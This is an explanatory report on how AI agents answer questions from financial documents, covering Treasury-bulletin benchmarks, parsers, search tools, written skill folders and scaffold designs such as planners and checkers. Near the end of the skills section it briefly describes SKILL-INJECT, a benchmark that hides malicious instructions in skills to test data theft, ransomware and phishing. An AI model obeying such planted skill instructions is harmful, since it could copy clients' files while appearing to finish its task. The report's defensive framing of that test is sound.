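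Opsahl-Ong and colleagues attribute a failure rate of 40–50% on raw PDFs to parsing errors such as misread numbers and misaligned tables. This is hard to reconcile with Opus's gain of only 6 points from parsed text. Some of the failed answers presumably had a second error, such as a wrong formula, that clean text did not fix. Databricks' parser also makes mistakes, such as getting two figures wrong in a 1950 bulletin's table of monthly spending.

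The official answers have also needed corrections. While building the benchmark, reviewers looked at questions on which AI agents disagreed and changed the official answer when an agent turned out to be right. After the first release, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also revised some questions and adopted revisions that GitHub users had suggested.

### Parsers, table formats and search tools

To compare individual parts, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built their own agent and ran it with the same three models. It averaged 50.4% with text from Databricks' parser, 38.4% with text from Docling, an open-source parser, and 31.1% with text from the commercial service unstructured.io. Converting the whole collection cost $178 with Databricks and $2,670 with unstructured.io. Better text also made the agent cheaper to run, at an average of $5.29 per question with Databricks' text and $8.18 with Docling's.

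Parsing documents badly may be no better than not parsing them at all. The makers' scaffolds averaged 34.1% on the original PDFs, slightly more than Databricks' agent scored on text parsed by unstructured.io, although the two tests used different scaffolds.

Databricks has an obvious interest in this comparison, but one design choice worked against its product. To make the benchmark hard, the researchers removed every question that two older agents had both answered correctly using Databricks' parsed text, and the parser had probably handled those questions well. A company with different documents, such as contracts or lab reports, should still run its own comparison on a few hundred pages.

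Whether tables were in HTML or Markdown made little difference. Seven of the eleven models scored higher with HTML, three scored higher with Markdown, and one tied, so Opsahl-Ong and colleagues concluded that HTML has a slight advantage. But the average score was 43.1% with HTML and 43.5% with Markdown, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9 points higher with Markdown. Most of the other differences were only one to three questions. Both formats kept the nested headings, which is probably what matters.

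Search tools made a larger difference, as the table shows.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | 51.1% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 50.4% |
| Vector search | 39.1% | 45.9% | 26.3% | 37.1% |
| Vector search, labelled passages | 49.6% | 49.6% | 33.8% | 44.3% |
| File search and labelled vector search | 51.9% | 53.4% | 45.1% | 50.1% |

File search let the agent search all the files for a phrase and read the surrounding lines. Vector search returned passages of about 1,000 tokens, and the agent often struggled with pieces of tables without their headings. Adding the document's name and date and the page and table titles to each passage recovered about half of the loss and cut the cost per question by about 44%.

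Opsahl-Ong and colleagues recommend combining file search with vector search, because the combination was the most accurate option for two of the three models and cost 6–13% less than file search alone with GPT-5.4 and Opus. But it cost more with Gemini, and on average it was no more accurate than file search alone. For a collection with consistent official vocabulary, like the Treasury's, file search alone is a sensible place to start. Vector search should help more when questions are worded differently from the documents.

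### Voting and human readers

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also ran each of three agents four times per question and took the most common answer, breaking ties at random. The gains were modest but consistent, and larger for the less accurate agents.

Voting over three attempts can help even an agent with 40% accuracy when the answers are numbers. If at least two attempts had to be right, the agent would succeed only 35% of the time. But wrong numbers often differ from one another. If they always did, one right answer and two wrong ones would make a three-way tie, and a random pick would be right a third of the time. This would add 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² / 3, or 14.4 points, for a total of about 50%. In practice, agents often repeat the same mistake, such as taking a figure from the wrong "Total" column, so voting helps less than this.

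People did worse than the agents. Three annotators who had helped write the benchmark each tried 30 questions they had not written or reviewed, drawn from a larger set that also included 113 easier ones.

| | People, PDFs | Agents, PDFs | Agents, parsed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection: accuracy | 34.6% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Whole collection: minutes per question | 31.4 | 15.4 | 3.5 |
| Right pages: accuracy | 51.1% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
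| Right pages: minutes per question | 19.2 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

People's most common mistake was choosing a figure closely related to the right one, such as total public debt instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also gave answers in the wrong units and made typing errors, which the agents never did, but people had no trouble reading the PDFs. The annotators were not Treasury analysts, and the grader accepted only exact answers, so an experienced analyst with a spreadsheet and a colleague to check the work would presumably score higher.

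### A new collection and a live contest

An agent that does well on the bulletins may have a scaffold that suits only them. Databricks tested for this in the summer of 2026 with a second benchmark, described in *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*. It has 90 questions about roughly 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. The early volumes have old spellings, wide fold-out tables and "do." for "ditto". The average question needs 6.7 documents, compared with about two in the first benchmark. AI agents wrote the questions, other agents tried to solve them, and people reviewed those that remained.

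Databricks then compared its own agent, Genie, with the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their models. It reports two average gains.

| Models in the comparison | Makers' scaffolds | Genie | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 26.0% | 50.0% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.5% | 52.8% | 15.3 |

Genie's average is nearly the same for both sets. Nearly all of the gap comes from the makers' scaffolds, which score much lower with the five models, some of which are cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored only 15.6% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The 24-point figure is therefore a fair guide for someone who plans to use a cheap model, but it overstates the gain for users of the strongest models. Each of the 90 questions is worth 1.1 points, so differences between single models are also imprecise.

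Genie worked from text that Databricks' parser had converted, while the other agents had to read the PDFs themselves, so the comparison does not isolate Genie's design either. In the first benchmark, parsed text alone raised the average score of the makers' scaffolds by 12.5 points, from 34.1% to 46.6%. Parsing may account for much of the 15.3-point difference on the new collection, although the models and questions were different. Databricks sells both the agent and the parser. Running Claude Code and Codex on the parsed text would show how much Genie itself adds.

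In Claude Code, Fable 5 kept trying to convert documents and cost an average of $37.36 per question. Genie cut this cost about ninefold, not counting the one-time cost of parsing, and raised accuracy by 14.4 points.

The same 90 questions were first used in a live contest for 11 university teams. The teams had prepared for two months on the original benchmark and saw the new documents only 36 hours before the start. According to Databricks' *Evaluating AI Agents Live at the Grounded Reasoning Cup*, they averaged about 41%. Stanford won with 63.3%, or 57 correct answers, using Claude Opus 4.8. People could help with the work, and each team could resubmit three answers, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of an agent working alone.

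The leading teams read documents in similar ways. They used parsed text, added information such as page labels or chart descriptions, and relied on keyword search, often alongside vector search. They kept links to the original PDFs, and Stanford's agent returned to the PDF when the parsed text lacked context. Doing so is easy to copy and guards against losing sub-headers in parsing. Every team failed to solve the same 18.8% of the questions.

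### Other financial documents

Databricks built both benchmarks from US Treasury records. Shu and colleagues tested an agent on company filings, using questions from FinQA. To make the search realistic, they had the agent search about 53,000 passages from all the reports instead of giving it the right page. With the older model DeepSeek-V3, their agent answered 76.8% of 1,147 test questions correctly. A simpler agent, which searched three times with a general vector search and reasoned in prose, scored 67.8%. The researchers also classified the errors made by a basic system and by their full agent.

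| Type of error | Basic system | Full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 208 | 25 |
| Extracting the wrong data | 120 | 79 |
| Formula or logic | 85 | 51 |
| Combining several tables | 76 | 77 |
| Terminology | 47 | 34 |
| Total | 536 | 266 |

Letting the model write code removed 88% of the arithmetic errors but did not reduce errors on questions that need several tables. Shu and colleagues say in one passage that these make up 42.1% of the remaining errors, but they count 77 of 266, or 28.9%. The lower figure is more trustworthy, and they use it in the rest of the paper. By that count, extracting the wrong data is slightly more common than multi-table errors.

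One of their examples shows how multiple tables can cause errors. A question asks what share of total segment revenue came from the Asia-Pacific region. The agent divided the region's $1,283 million by a "total segment revenue" of $4,892 million and got 26.2%. The expected answer, 27.1%, uses the consolidated total of $4,731 million from another table, which excludes sales between the company's own segments. An analyst might defend the agent's answer, since the figure it used has the same name as the one in the question. Some errors of this kind probably come from ambiguous questions.

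Shu and colleagues found a different ranking of search methods from the one on the Treasury bulletins. With the same reasoning method, accuracy was 69.4% with keyword search, 71.9% with general vector search, 73.9% with a combination of the two, and 76.8% with a vector search trained on financial text. The training used pairs of easily confused passages, such as the same measure in two different years. The two studies differ in what the searches returned. Shu and colleagues stored the column headings with every row, so vector search was not hampered by tables without headings. Their keyword search also ranked passages only once for each query, whereas the agents on the bulletins could read the text around a match and search again.

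*FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of documents, including bank statements, audit material and investment reports. It has 2,026 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and a judge model grades the answers. The benchmark draws partly on existing collections, including OfficeQA Pro and FinanceBench, so it is not fully independent of them. A search system that keeps the structure of each page scored 72.2% on the Chinese questions and 66.9% on the English ones, while a light retrieval system without that structure scored 62.4% and 59.9%. This was not a controlled test, because the first system used GPT-5.4 and the second used GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 is the newer model, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the gap.

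Page structure was not enough for English government bulletins, on which the structured system scored 37.7%, while Codex with GPT-5.5, which could search repeatedly and run tools, scored 70.4%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that questions about these bulletins require linking policy statements to amounts and periods in other parts of a document. Agents used about 31,000 to 46,000 tokens per question, while the structured system used about 16,000, so a company might send simple lookups to the structured system.

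On comparison questions, systems often made mistakes after finding the right evidence. They compared figures from different periods, used a company-wide value when the question was about one segment, confused a percentage change with a change in percentage points, or dropped the minus sign from a figure in a cash-flow table.

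## Giving the agent written procedures

An agent can have the right data and still break a rule that every analyst learns, such as keeping the minus sign on a negative cash-flow figure. The simplest remedy is to write the rule down. Engineers can put rules in the system prompt, but a prompt that covered every task in a firm would leave too little room for the documents the agent has to read. Many firms therefore keep their procedures in skill folders, which the agent opens only when a task needs them.

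### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with one required file, whose header gives a name and a short description and whose body gives the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main scaffolds handle these folders. At the start of a session, the software puts only the names and descriptions into the model's context. The model decides from the descriptions whether a skill fits the task, and if it asks for one, the software adds the body to the context. The agent reads or runs the other files as it needs them.

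Loading only a short description of each skill at first saves a lot of space. Half of the public skills that Li and colleagues sampled for SkillsBench have instructions shorter than about 1,200 tokens. Fifty skills of that length would take up 60,000 tokens, while fifty descriptions of 40 tokens each take up 2,000. But the agent then has to recognise from a line or two that a skill applies.

The model receives a system prompt on every call, but a skill's instructions only after opening the skill. Retrieval returns a fact, such as Pell's operating income, while a skill contains instructions for using that fact. A tool runs when the agent calls it, but a skill is only text, which the model can ignore. The difference is smaller when the skill includes a script for the agent to run.

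A skill for comparing the two invented retailers, Harrow and Pell, might look like this:

```
name: comparing-operating-margins
description: Use to compare operating margins across companies
  from their annual filings. Not for banks or insurers.

1. Use each company's latest filing, which may restate earlier years.
2. Search the notes for store closures, restructuring, impairments
   and legal settlements. Add back each one-off charge.
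3. Run margins.py on the figures. Round only the final answer.
4. Give each margin as reported and as adjusted. List every
   adjustment with its page number.

Do not add back a charge that recurs every year.
If a note gives no amount, report the unadjusted margin and say so.
```

Step 2 gives the agent words to search for, so it is more likely to find the note on Pell's store closures and to rank Pell ahead of Harrow.

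### What SkillsBench found

SkillsBench, which Li and colleagues released in February 2026, compares agents on the same tasks with and without skills that people chose for those tasks. A program grades each result. The table shows the first and latest versions.

| | February 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Professional domains | 11 | 8 |
| Pairs of model and scaffold | 7 | 18 |
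| Attempts | 7,308 | 9,396 |
| Average pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Average pass rate with chosen skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Tasks with lower pass rates with skills | 16 | 13 |

*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions, because the benchmark's maintainers replaced some tasks and changed the instructions or skills of others. The rise in pass rates therefore does not show how much the models improved. But the gain from skills was about 16 points in both versions, even though the models and some tasks differed.

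In the February version, the gains ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, with 15.1 in finance. The average domain has fewer than eight tasks, so these figures are rough. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where a model's training covers the procedures poorly, which would explain the small gain in software engineering.

The gains on some tasks were very large. One task in the latest version asks the agent to analyse hedge funds' holdings from filings with the US securities regulator. No attempt succeeded without the skill, while 68.5% succeeded with it. The skill covered how to look up a fund, how the filings are organised and how to compare quarters. On a task that involved Excel pivot tables, agents usually loaded the data correctly but failed to build the tables. Step-by-step instructions for the relevant software library raised the pass rate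 from 1.9% to 40.7%.

These gains are close to a best case. Reviewers approved 87 of 400 submitted tasks, accepting only those that were much easier with skills. Li and colleagues also chose good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The successful skills often stated the exact file format that the grader checked. Clients care about formats too, but some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the grading program will accept.

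Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no length-matched control. Length probably does not explain the gain, though, since added length did not raise scores in the studies that used such a control. The choice of tasks and the kind of work are probably more serious limits. All the tasks run in a command-line environment, so the results may not carry over to agents that operate office software through a screen.

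### How many skills, and how much detail

In the February version, tasks that came with four or more skills gained far less than tasks with two or three, and the latest version shows a similar pattern.

| Skills supplied | Tasks | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 |
| Two or three | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 |
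| Four or more | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |

This comparison is between different tasks, and written advice may help less with the kind of task that needs four skills. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points on average, but these also differ from the other tasks, and five are too few to show why. The settings that Li and colleagues list also limited the software to the latest 8,000 tokens of each conversation, so a long skill could have pushed out other things the agent needed.

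In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks in four ways and ran every version five times per task with two models.

| Version of the skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| General principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure without an example | 61.3% | 44.0% |
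| Procedure with one worked example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Step-by-step checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version raised scores, by 26.7 to 36.0 points with GPT-5.5 and by 18.0 to 26.0 points with DeepSeek. The level of detail mattered much less. The checklist scored 0.7 points higher than general principles with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points lower with DeepSeek, and both differences could be due to chance. Adding an example changed the score by about one point. Xu and Wu calculated that their test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 16 points, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from one style.

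GPT-5.5 gained about twice as much in Xu and Wu's test as in the full SkillsBench, where the original skills added 15.8 points in one scaffold and 19.7 in another. The scores with skills were almost the same in both tests, at 66.5% to 67.3%, but the scores without them were 15 to 20 points lower in Xu and Wu's. They used a subset of the tasks and set the model to reason less, and either choice could have lowered the score without skills. Their rerun confirms that good skills help on SkillsBench tasks, but it provides little evidence about other tasks or weaker skills.

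### Ordinary public skills

Public skills for software work have much less effect. According to the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), SWE-Skills-Bench tests 49 of them on about 565 tasks in real code repositories. Yang and Fan report that 39 of the 49 skills gave no gain.

In Yang and Fan's own test, web-development skills slightly lowered pass rates, and a fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lost 2.0 points. Yang and Fan matched 31 popular skills to 50 projects, which gave 117 suitable pairs. Depending on the model, the skill raised the pass rate in only 17% to 36% of the pairs. It also raised token use by 72% to 91% for three of the models and by 394% for DeepSeek. These increases are larger than necessary because the researchers put the skill's instructions in the prompt from the start instead of letting the agent open them.

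The clearest losses came on easy tasks, where pass rates fell by between 4.0 and 10.7 points. In one trace, for example, the agent built a web form on which the heading and the button both read "Create Blog", and the test failed because it found two matches. Without the skill, the agent renamed the button "Submit" on its second try and passed. The skill advised naming the action on buttons, so the agent with the skill chose "Create Blog Post", which still matched the heading's text, and the project ended there.

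Public skills can still change how an agent works. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 100 on two measures: whether the agent achieved the goal, and whether it followed the skill's prescribed method, such as using a particular library.

| Model | Goal, no skill | Goal, with skill | Prescribed way, no skill | Prescribed way, with skill |
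|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 79.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 |

The agents could nearly always reach the goal without help, so there was little room for improvement on that measure. The test design guaranteed part of the gain in matching a firm's preferences, because an agent that has never seen those preferences can match them only by luck. Shaposhnikov and colleagues work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, and they told the agents that the relevant skills were available. Even so, the result is useful for a firm that wants every report to follow the same conventions, and it shows that some models follow written instructions much more closely than others.

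The choice of tasks may explain why these studies' results differ from those of SkillsBench. SkillsBench selected tasks that agents mostly failed without specialised instructions, whereas web development is common in training data and popular guides to it mostly repeat what the models already know. A company's own procedures are probably more like the SkillsBench tasks when they depend on unwritten conventions, and more like web development when any textbook would cover them.

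### Skills that a model writes

Having a model write the skills would be much cheaper. The February version of SkillsBench found no benefit from this, and in the latest version agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills.

| Scaffold and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Chosen skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
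| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

An agent first read the task and wrote a skill for that kind of work, but was told not to solve the task. A new agent then attempted the task with the skill installed. Li and colleagues read 12 attempts by Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the second agent never opened or mentioned the skill. An unopened skill should not lower an agent's score by 11 points, so something else about these runs may have lowered the scores. It is safer to conclude that the self-written skills did not help and that the size of the loss is uncertain.

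When agents did use such a skill, they could end up treating its writer's guess as a rule. For a task about calculating the mass of a scanned 3D part, the agent writing the skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and built a conversion into the script. In both attempts, the agent using the skill ran the script without questioning the units and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The maintainers later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task may have been ambiguous, but neither agent noticed that the units were open to question.

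*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this finding. Its benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks across six roles, such as project manager and data scientist. It also has 22 skills, each in a handwritten and a model-written version. The paper reports detailed results for 13 models on the four roles where skills mattered most, which gives 52 comparisons between the two versions. Models scored higher with the model-written version in 37 of them and lower in 13.

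The most likely reason for the conflict is that AFTER's models did not have to find or open the skill, the step at which most of the SkillsBench agents failed. Each model answered in a single call, without tools, and the skill's text was already in its prompt. The handwritten skills in AFTER were also weaker. Belikova and colleagues adapted them from public sources, and in 21 of the 52 comparisons they scored lower than no skill. Even the better of the two versions, picked after the results were in, added only 2.8 points on average across the benchmark. AFTER therefore shows that a model can write a general guide as good as many public ones, but not that it can replace an expert who knows a firm's procedures.

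A model can write a better skill once it has succeeded at a task. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, collected five earlier runs for each task and turned them into either a skill or a cleaned-up record of the steps, called workflow memory. The table shows pass rates for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex on SkillsBench tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

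| What the agent received | SkillsBench tasks | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 59.4% |
| Record of five successful runs | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Skill from five successful runs | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Record of five failed runs | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| Skill from five failed runs | 45.0% | 51.6% |

A skill that the model wrote after five successes added 16 to 22 points, while one written after five failures made the agent perform worse than it did with no skill. With Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2, a skill written from three successes and two failures led to a 74.6% pass rate when its writer knew which runs had succeeded, and 40.0% when it did not. Jiang and colleagues appear to have tested each skill on the same task that the earlier runs came from. If so, these gains show that an agent can repeat a solution, and they would probably be smaller on new tasks of the same kind.

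### Finding a skill, and remembering past work

Most of these tests gave the agent the right skill, but in practice an agent has to choose from whatever skills its owner has installed. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* tested agents that had to search 34,000 real skills. The gains from skills shrank as conditions became more realistic, and in the hardest cases pass rates were close to those without skills. Rewriting the retrieved skills for the task recovered much of the loss if the originals were reasonably good and relevant.

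Jiang and colleagues found a different pattern with smaller collections that always contained the right skill. As the collection grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the pass rate stayed roughly level, at 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100. Agents often opened several skills, including the right one. Related skills may also have served as substitutes, or the skills may have made little difference on these tasks. Skills with similar subjects were the hardest to tell apart. When agents only had to name the useful skills, 78% of their choices were right in a collection of five random skills and 53% in one of five similar skills.

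The scaffold affects whether a model uses its skills. In the latest SkillsBench results, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points from skills in Google's scaffold and 19.0 in the open-source OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. Li and colleagues report that some scaffolds reliably open skills, while in others the agent acknowledges a skill and then continues without it.

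Memory makes the benefit of skills harder to measure, because an agent's note about how a task went last time can help it in much the same way as a skill. Dong and colleagues designed SkillBuffBench to separate the two effects. They plan to run each task with no skill, with a skill that a person picked, and with a library of skills that the agent must search, and to repeat all three with memory on and off. They plan to test four scaffolds and 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, with three attempts per combination, for a total of 3,168 runs. There are no results yet. The benchmark currently has only four tasks, from biology and materials science, so even complete results would be weak evidence about office work.

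The best comparison of skills and memory so far is by Jiang and colleagues. Across 528 matched sets of runs, agents passed 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with neither. Skills beat workflow memory by about 6 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 11.4. They beat having neither by under 3 points, and an interval of similar width would include zero. The skills average includes skills built from failed runs, which lowered it. Agents given records of earlier runs also ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% with skills, probably because the records were long and included dead ends.

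### Why skills work

Jiang and colleagues favour the view that a skill helps by keeping the agent to a known series of steps that it could have worked out itself, rather than by supplying knowledge that the model lacks. They had a model compare runs of the same task with and without a skill and label what the skill had done. The skill had provided a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks, in 65.7% of cases. It had supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%.

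Their count of how runs ended supports this view. The table shows some of the categories, each as a share of all runs.

| Problem | Without a skill | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Software environment set up wrongly | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Error in the algorithm | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Work checked without running it | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 10.0% |

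Skills nearly eliminated setup failures and halved format errors, but had little effect on reasoning errors. They also introduced a new problem, since agents often applied a skill mechanically or ignored the part that mattered.

But the 4.5% figure is a poor guide to skills that experts write. Jiang and colleagues' skills came from agents' own earlier runs, so they could hardly contain facts that the agents had failed to find. Agents also solved 59.1% of the tasks without help, so many of the successes that the judge credited to a procedure would have happened anyway. A person checked the categories of failure but not the labels for what each skill had done.

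Missing knowledge matters more in other tests, such as the hedge-fund task and Sha and colleagues' questions about obscure documented details, where no attempt succeeded without the right skill. Each explanation therefore holds for some tasks, and repeated attempts can help show which one applies. An agent that passes a task in two of five attempts already has the knowledge it needs, so a short list of steps and checks may make it more consistent. An agent that fails every time and never takes the decisive step, such as looking for one-off charges, probably needs new information.

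### What to write, and what to leave out

Li and colleagues compared attempts with and without skills on the ten tasks that gained most. The useful skills identified the right data source and its quirks, specified the exact output format, and included facts that a correct answer must satisfy. Many also included a working script with sensible default settings, and their descriptions were specific enough for the agent to recognise the task at once. Shaposhnikov and colleagues found that skills with a definite sequence of steps changed agents' behaviour more than general recommendations did. The share of instructions that agents followed rose by 38 percentage points for media and file processing, and by 17 for testing and code quality.

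A skill should also specify when it does not apply and include a simpler method for easy cases. Li and colleagues traced many of the losses on SkillsBench to skills that prescribed a single method, which was sound in principle but too heavy for the task or too hard for the agent to debug. The harm was usually small. The largest drop on any task, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer successes in 54 attempts, so several of the 13 losses may be due to chance.

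Prohibitions can help an agent without adding much text. Yang and Fan took five pairs of skill and project where the skill had helped, and removed one part of the skill at a time. Rules about what not to do contributed 3.1 points, while rules about what to do had no measurable effect. The interval for the prohibitions runs from −3.3 to +9.8 points, so the evidence is weaker than Yang and Fan suggest. Code examples used by far the most input tokens, about 34,000 per run. They helped DeepSeek by 8.3 points but hurt Claude Sonnet 4 by 15.3 points, perhaps because Claude copied the example where its own approach would have been better.

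A skill should usually omit advice that any competent model already follows, because it only adds length. It should also omit unchecked assumptions and details specific to one past case, such as a file name or a final figure. Where a fact may vary, as with the millimetres, the skill should tell the agent to verify it. A skill that suits one job can also harm performance on another. Belikova and colleagues found that a PDF-handling skill improved on either project managers' or data scientists' tasks lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points on the other group's tasks.

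### Noticing a skill that does harm

A harmful skill is easy to miss because the agent still produces plausible work. Tests with and without the skill should therefore include easy tasks the agent already solves. A firm that tested only the hard tasks it wrote the skill for would have missed most of the losses Yang and Fan found.

When a task's outcome changes, the first thing to check is whether the agent opened the skill. If it didn't, the problem is probably the skill's description, and rewriting the instructions will not help. If the agent opened the skill and then did worse, the point where the two attempts diverge usually shows which rule was responsible, as with the button that had to name its action. A skill that helps overall can still contain a bad rule, so Shaposhnikov and colleagues score each requirement separately. In one of their examples, agents switched from an outdated command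 to the new one only when they had the skill. A requirement that the agent meets equally well without the skill is a candidate for deletion.

Across Yang and Fan's 117 pairs, a skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another. A database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate on one project by 33 points but lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22. A company should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes models, and remove skills that no longer make a difference.

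Skills from outside the company also need a security review, because an agent may follow any instruction in a skill. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* lists a benchmark called SKILL-INJECT, which hides malicious instructions in skills to test for data theft, ransomware and phishing. Comparing pass rates would not reveal such a skill, since the agent could finish its task correctly while copying a client's files.

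## Structuring the agent's reasoning: plans, checks and controllers

A skill can list the steps of a task, but the agent still decides when to follow them, when to check its work and when to stop. Engineers can take some of these decisions from the agent by building a plan, a check or a fixed order of steps into the scaffold. These aids are meant for agents that have the information they need and know the procedure, but lose track of the task or deliver unchecked work.

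### Five designs for one task

Suppose the analyst now wants a one-page note comparing Harrow's and Pell's operating margins over three years. The note needs six margins, each adjusted for one-off charges, and a page number for every figure.

The standard design is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which adds a short passage of reasoning before each action in the ordinary agent loop. After finding that Pell's margin fell from 12% to 10%, for example, the model might write that a one-off charge could explain the drop, and then search the notes to the accounts. Reasoning after every result helps the agent abandon an approach that the evidence no longer supports. The extra text adds little overhead, but nothing in the scaffold keeps track of the whole task, so after forty turns the agent may write the note with five margins instead of six.

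A planner-then-executor scaffold first calls the model without tools, so it can only write a plan, such as "find income and revenue for each company and year, search each year's notes for one-off charges, calculate, then write". The software then starts a fresh conversation with the plan and the tools, and the model carries out the steps. Having a plan makes it harder to forget the sixth margin. The planning call takes little compute, but the model writes the plan before it has opened any filings. If Pell changed the end of its fiscal year, the plan will have no step for making the years comparable, and the executor may not add one.

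A separate checker is another model call that reviews the draft. It receives the request, the note and ideally the filings, but not the first model's reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. It approves the note or lists its faults, and the first model revises. The check is done in a separate call because models tend to approve their own work. The checker has to read the sources again, which can nearly double the cost, and it may flag correct statements as errors. Unlike voting, it can handle a long memorandum. A checker that sees only the note can detect that a margin is missing, but not that the note omits a store-closure charge disclosed in the filings.

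A controller is an ordinary program that decides what happens next. For this note, it might offer only search tools until the agent has recorded all twelve figures with page numbers, then unlock the calculator, and then block delivery until a checking program has passed the note. If the agent edits the note after that, the controller cancels the pass, so the agent can't deliver an unchecked version. A controller takes almost no compute to run, but an engineer has to know the right order of steps in advance, and a bad rule blocks good work. If Pell published its first accounts only two years ago, this controller would never unlock the calculator, because the third year's figures wouldn't exist.

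The scaffold can also divide the work among several agents, such as a reader for each company and a writer. This saves context space, but every agent needs its own briefing, and the writer knows only what the readers pass on. In tests by Ke and colleagues, agents did much worse on office tasks when they had to work through specialists. Web research may suit this design better, since separate searches depend less on one another, but the reported gain is small for the complexity added. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start helper agents improved its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

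### Three designs on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three of these designs on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The test used the 53 questions at the easiest level and the 86 at the next, with three attempts at each question. Starace registered the predictions before collecting the data.

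The ReAct scaffold was a standard version from a public library. The planner-then-executor scaffold worked as described above. The third scaffold used the same model in three roles. A planner wrote a short list of next steps, an actor carried them out with tools, and a rater either accepted the answer or sent it back with a reason. The table shows the share of Level 2 questions answered correctly.

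| Model | ReAct | Planner, then executor | Planner, actor and rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 24.5% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 82.2% | 77.9% |

Opus gained 28 points from changing the scaffold, the largest spread for any model, but this is probably an overestimate. The table leaves out 242 attempts with Claude models, all in the two structured scaffolds, that crashed because Anthropic's service returned an error code the software could not read. The error tended to occur after the software had trimmed earlier steps from the context, so the crashed attempts were probably long and difficult. If they all count as failures, the spread for Opus is 14 points. The true figure is likely between the two.

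The tools differed too. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so part of their advantage may come from better tools. Only the comparison between the two structured scaffolds isolates the effect of the design. They scored about one point apart with Opus. The version with a rater scored 26 points higher with Haiku and 11 points lower with Gemini. A weak model may write poor plans that it has no chance to revise, which would explain Haiku's result, but Starace did not test this.

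Starace predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached files, where the order of operations matters. Only one of the ten combinations of model and level supported this prediction, while four contradicted it and five were unclear. The one supporting result disappeared once Starace excluded the crashed attempts. But this was a weak test, with only 16 such questions. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the file questions at Level 2 correctly with ReAct, so planning could not improve their scores there, and Haiku read documents badly with every scaffold.

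Agents with structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often. Starace counted how many of the Level 2 attempts with at least one failed tool call still ended in a correct answer.

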